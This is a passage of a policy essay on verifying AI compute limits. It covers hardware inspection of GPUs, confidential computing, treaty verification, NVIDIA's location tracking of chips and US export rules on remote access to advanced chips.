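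Several proposed checks don't depend on the vendors' keys, such as random challenges to the GPUs. An inspector might have a GPU do a quick calculation that uses the weights of the model it is supposed to be running. A GPU without those weights in its memory couldn't finish in time. To cheat, the owner would have to get past this test as well as the attestation report and the power sensors. The test can show that the declared model is loaded, but a GPU with spare memory could hold a second model beside it.

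## How does the answer change with who owns the chips and who sets the rules?

The owner of a server can open it, choose the software on its host, and decide whether to switch on confidential mode, but a customer who rents it over the internet can do none of this. An inspection method that works in a commercial cloud may therefore fail in a government's own data centre.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to avoid detection, from overt ones, who are willing to break the rules openly. They apply this to four settings for flexHEG:

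| Setting | Who might attack | Scale of the effort | What the enclosure has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company, covertly | A few trusted employees | Show signs of tampering |
| Checking a treaty | A state, covertly | Possibly hundreds of specialists | Show signs of tampering |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state, perhaps openly | Possibly thousands of experts | Disable the chip before an attacker gets in |
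| Protecting AI systems | Outside thieves or rogue employees | One compromised device may be enough | Keep secrets in |

Domestic oversight covers both companies that rent GPUs and companies that own them, but confidential mode affects these two groups very differently. Petrie and Aarne do not have a separate category for chips sold to a buyer the seller's government distrusts.

### A customer renting cloud GPUs

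In this case, the customer is the party who might cheat, but they can't tamper with the hardware unless the cloud company helps. Confidential mode protects the customer from both the cloud company and a regulator's processor on the link, so the customer gains more from it than in the other three cases.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering. The cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify some facts about customers' work, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

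Most of this would rely on information that cloud companies already collect, such as billing records and basic data on hardware use. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job used and to recognize large training runs. It isn't enough to show what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. In 2024, a cloud company could verify such details only with direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, confidential computing could let customers prove these details without revealing anything else.

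Confidential computing follows a stricter principle: the customer decides what to trust. Supporters of this principle would say that a regulator's inspector belongs inside the trust boundary only if the customer invites it. Heim and colleagues' proposal can satisfy them as long as the proofs are voluntary. If the law makes a proof a condition of renting GPUs, the customer can refuse only by not renting them.

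The disagreement is mostly about who is harmed when something goes wrong. If an inspector leaks patient scans, the hospital and its patients suffer, which is a good reason to let the hospital choose its inspector. If a customer secretly trains a dangerous model, the model may harm people who had no say in the decision. That is a reason to require some evidence from customers, but it doesn't justify giving a regulator the scans.

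The cloud company's own records can support limits on the amount of computing. The permit procedure fits well for a list of approved programs, because the customer can't physically attack the CPU that signs the report. The main weakness is that the cloud company earns money from the customers it is supposed to check, so the regulator would also have to audit the cloud company.

### A developer with its own data centre

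An AI company that owns its data centre is its own host operator, so it doesn't need protection from the operator. Confidential mode still protects its models from rogue employees and from hackers who have broken into the host. It also still hides the work from a regulator's processor on the link.

Heim and colleagues want their rules to also cover developers that supply their own computing, so that a company can't escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. But in these cases there is no independent intermediary, because the company under investigation also keeps the records.

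Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve only a few employees, since any of them might become a whistleblower. They also mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests. Random inspections would limit physical tampering to the number of chips the company could plausibly report as lost. If a company with 100,000 H100s could explain the loss of 1% of them, those 1,000 chips would need at least 1.6 years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, but only about six days to reach 10^24. Such inspections could therefore help enforce a high limit on training size much better than a low one.

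This developer can also avoid most of the encryption problem by switching confidential mode off. An admission processor on the PCIe link would then receive plaintext, and the company would expose its work only to its own staff and the inspector. It would have to restrict access to the host machines more tightly, because anyone who controlled one could copy a model from it. The company could instead keep confidential mode on and use the permit procedure, but the regulator would then depend on a report from a CPU that the company can open and attack. Ordinary mode, with the GPU and the inspector sealed in one enclosure, is probably the better choice here.

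Switching off confidential mode is a worse choice for outsiders whose data the developer handles. If the hospital sends its scans to a model in this data centre, the developer's administrators and the inspector could both read them. The developer could keep confidential mode on for the servers that handle customers' requests and switch it off only on those that train models. The inspector would then need evidence, perhaps from power sensors, that nobody was training models on the confidential servers.

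### States that verify a treaty

Under a treaty, the party that might cheat is a state that runs its own data centres. Foreigners cannot see its work beforehand, and it will want to keep it that way. Petrie and Aarne point out that domestic regulators might rely on a cloud company to check how developers use their chips, but that there may be nobody all parties to a treaty would trust with such a detailed view.

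Confidential mode would hide a state's work from a foreign inspector monitoring the link, but its attestation reports would give the inspector little assurance, because the inspected state controls the machines that sign them.

The parties could design an inspector together, as the flexHEG proposal suggests, but a state that helps with the design could plant a weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Each side also has to worry about sabotage by the other. A device that can block forbidden work might contain a hidden trigger that stops all work or introduces small errors to slow down research. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

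An inspector that only reports violations is less dangerous in this respect than one that can block work. It is also easier to build, because the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. But a state that openly leaves the treaty can keep using its chips. Preventing that would require an enclosure that disables the chip when someone attacks it. Thousands of experts might then look for a flaw they could exploit on every chip the state owns.

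Petrie and Aarne argue that flexHEG doesn't have to be perfectly secure, as long as cheaters usually lose more than they gain. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Nuclear arms treaties with on-site inspections are a better precedent.

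Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if work had begun when they published this estimate in April 2025, the transition would last until around the start of 2029 at the earliest. A treaty before then would have to rely on devices added to existing servers, or on chip counts, power measurements and visits.

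### Chips exported to a distrusted buyer

A buyer of exported chips may never have agreed to any limit on training. The seller's government sees the buyer as the adversary, while the buyer may fear that government and the chip vendor it regulates. Treaty enforcement is the closest of Petrie and Aarne's settings to this case, because the buyer has the chips and may be willing to break the seller's conditions openly.

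Confidential mode can protect the buyer's customers from the buyer. It also hides the customers' work from an inspector on the link, but it doesn't protect anyone from a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A distrustful buyer would see a licence that needs regular renewal as a kill switch, and NVIDIA opposes kill switches and backdoors, as Reber wrote.

NVIDIA has since accepted a different kind of control. In November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the aim is to help detect smuggling. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers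 to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Delays reveal distance because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a question to a chip and gets the answer *t* milliseconds later, then

*distance to the chip ≤ 100 × t kilometres*

A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so it can't respond to a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the response, but this only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, the owner would need a device in Singapore that could respond with the chip's key.

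Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not always Singapore from Malaysia, just across the strait. NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement will start.

Fleet Intelligence is compatible with NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches, because tracking a chip doesn't disable it. It is harder to reconcile with the "No Spyware" in the title of Reber's post. NVIDIA can reply that the neoclouds know about the software and accept it as a condition of supply, but neoclouds that need the chips have little choice.

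These location checks can't stop a smuggler who disconnects a chip from the internet. But NVIDIA would learn that the chip was missing and could refuse to sell more to the company that lost it.

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking mandatory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft includes three methods: visits to facilities, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately,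 "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott had just given the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, also reports Scott's support. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

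### What US law asks cloud companies to know

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. For years, US export law largely didn't cover this. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its export rules didn't apply to the sale of computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

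The bureau narrowed that exemption on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get one.

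Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At full speed, they could do 10^24 operations in about eight days and 10^26 in a little over two years. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between two connected buildings.

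A cloud company can apply nearly all of this to encrypted work. It has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing they use, and confidential mode hides none of that. NVIDIA has begun asking similar questions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state each one's capacity needs before NVIDIA allocates any chips.

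One exemption does depend on what the customer computes. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 GPUs for its recommender system and secretly train a language model on some of them. The data centre's operator could examine the work in ordinary mode, but in confidential mode it would have to trust the retailer, look for suspicious patterns in power draw, or ask for proof that only an approved program was running. This exemption is the clearest place in current export law for something like the permit procedure.

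The operator may also want to avoid learning too much, because the rule depends on what it knows. Confidential mode helps only to a limited extent, because US export regulations treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge. An operator who encrypted everything and ignored obvious warning signs could still be liable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule includes no duty to read encrypted workloads and no ban on confidential mode. An earlier US policy, Executive Order 14110, came closer to regulating the workload itself. According to Heim and colleagues, the order, since revoked, directed cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

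Heim and colleagues also point to laws that make cloud companies detect and report child sexual abuse material. But the main US provision, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, requires companies to report material they know about and explicitly doesn't require them to search for it. A similar rule for AI training would have little effect on confidential sessions, because the cloud company would rarely know what they contained.

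Data protection law could also restrict an inspector. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. A cloud company that decided on its own to read a hospital's scans would have trouble meeting these conditions. A legislature could create a legal basis by making inspection compulsory, but it would have to show that reading health data was necessary and proportionate. An inspector that reads only the program avoids most of this problem.

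### Refusing confidential mode

A government could also make workloads readable by telling cloud companies to leave confidential mode off, which would need no new hardware. An admission processor would then receive plaintext, but the cloud company's administrators and anyone who broke into the host could read it too.

A ban on confidential mode would force the hospital to expose its patients' scans or stop renting GPUs. An AI company that runs its model on rented servers would risk losing the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data may require only one compromised device, while evading limits on chip use might require thousands. The ban would remove protection from every server to catch violations that usually involve very many of them. It might even help a distrusted state, which could steal a finished model instead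 of acquiring the chips to train one.

A ban on confidential mode would mostly hurt companies that rent GPUs. A large developer with its own data centre still controls the building and the staff, while a start-up or a hospital may have no alternative to renting. Some customers would move to countries that still allowed confidential mode, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could migrate to places with weaker oversight. The ban would also conflict with the first role they give cloud companies, protecting AI systems from theft.

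The benefit to the regulator would also be limited, because a dishonest customer could disguise a forbidden program, and even an inspector with full access to the code might misjudge it.

A milder policy would allow confidential mode only for approved customers. This would suit export controls, which already depend on the customer's identity, but it would suit limits on training much less well. A leading AI company would easily pass an identity check, even though it is one of the few customers able to train a model above a high limit. A small foreign charity might fail the check, even though it could never afford such a training run.

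It would make more sense to base the condition for using confidential mode on the number of chips. A server with eight H100s would need about 200 years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so a regulator who sets the limit there has no reason to inspect it. A hospital could use confidential mode freely on one such server, while a customer who wanted a thousand would have to provide a permit or some other proof. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a single server could reach it in about two years, so the exemption would need a time limit.

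A cloud company can enforce such an exemption without any keys, because it knows how many servers each customer rents and how they are connected. But it can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, so someone could divide a training run between ten cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each. Slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient, but the regulator would have to combine the companies' customer records to rule it out.
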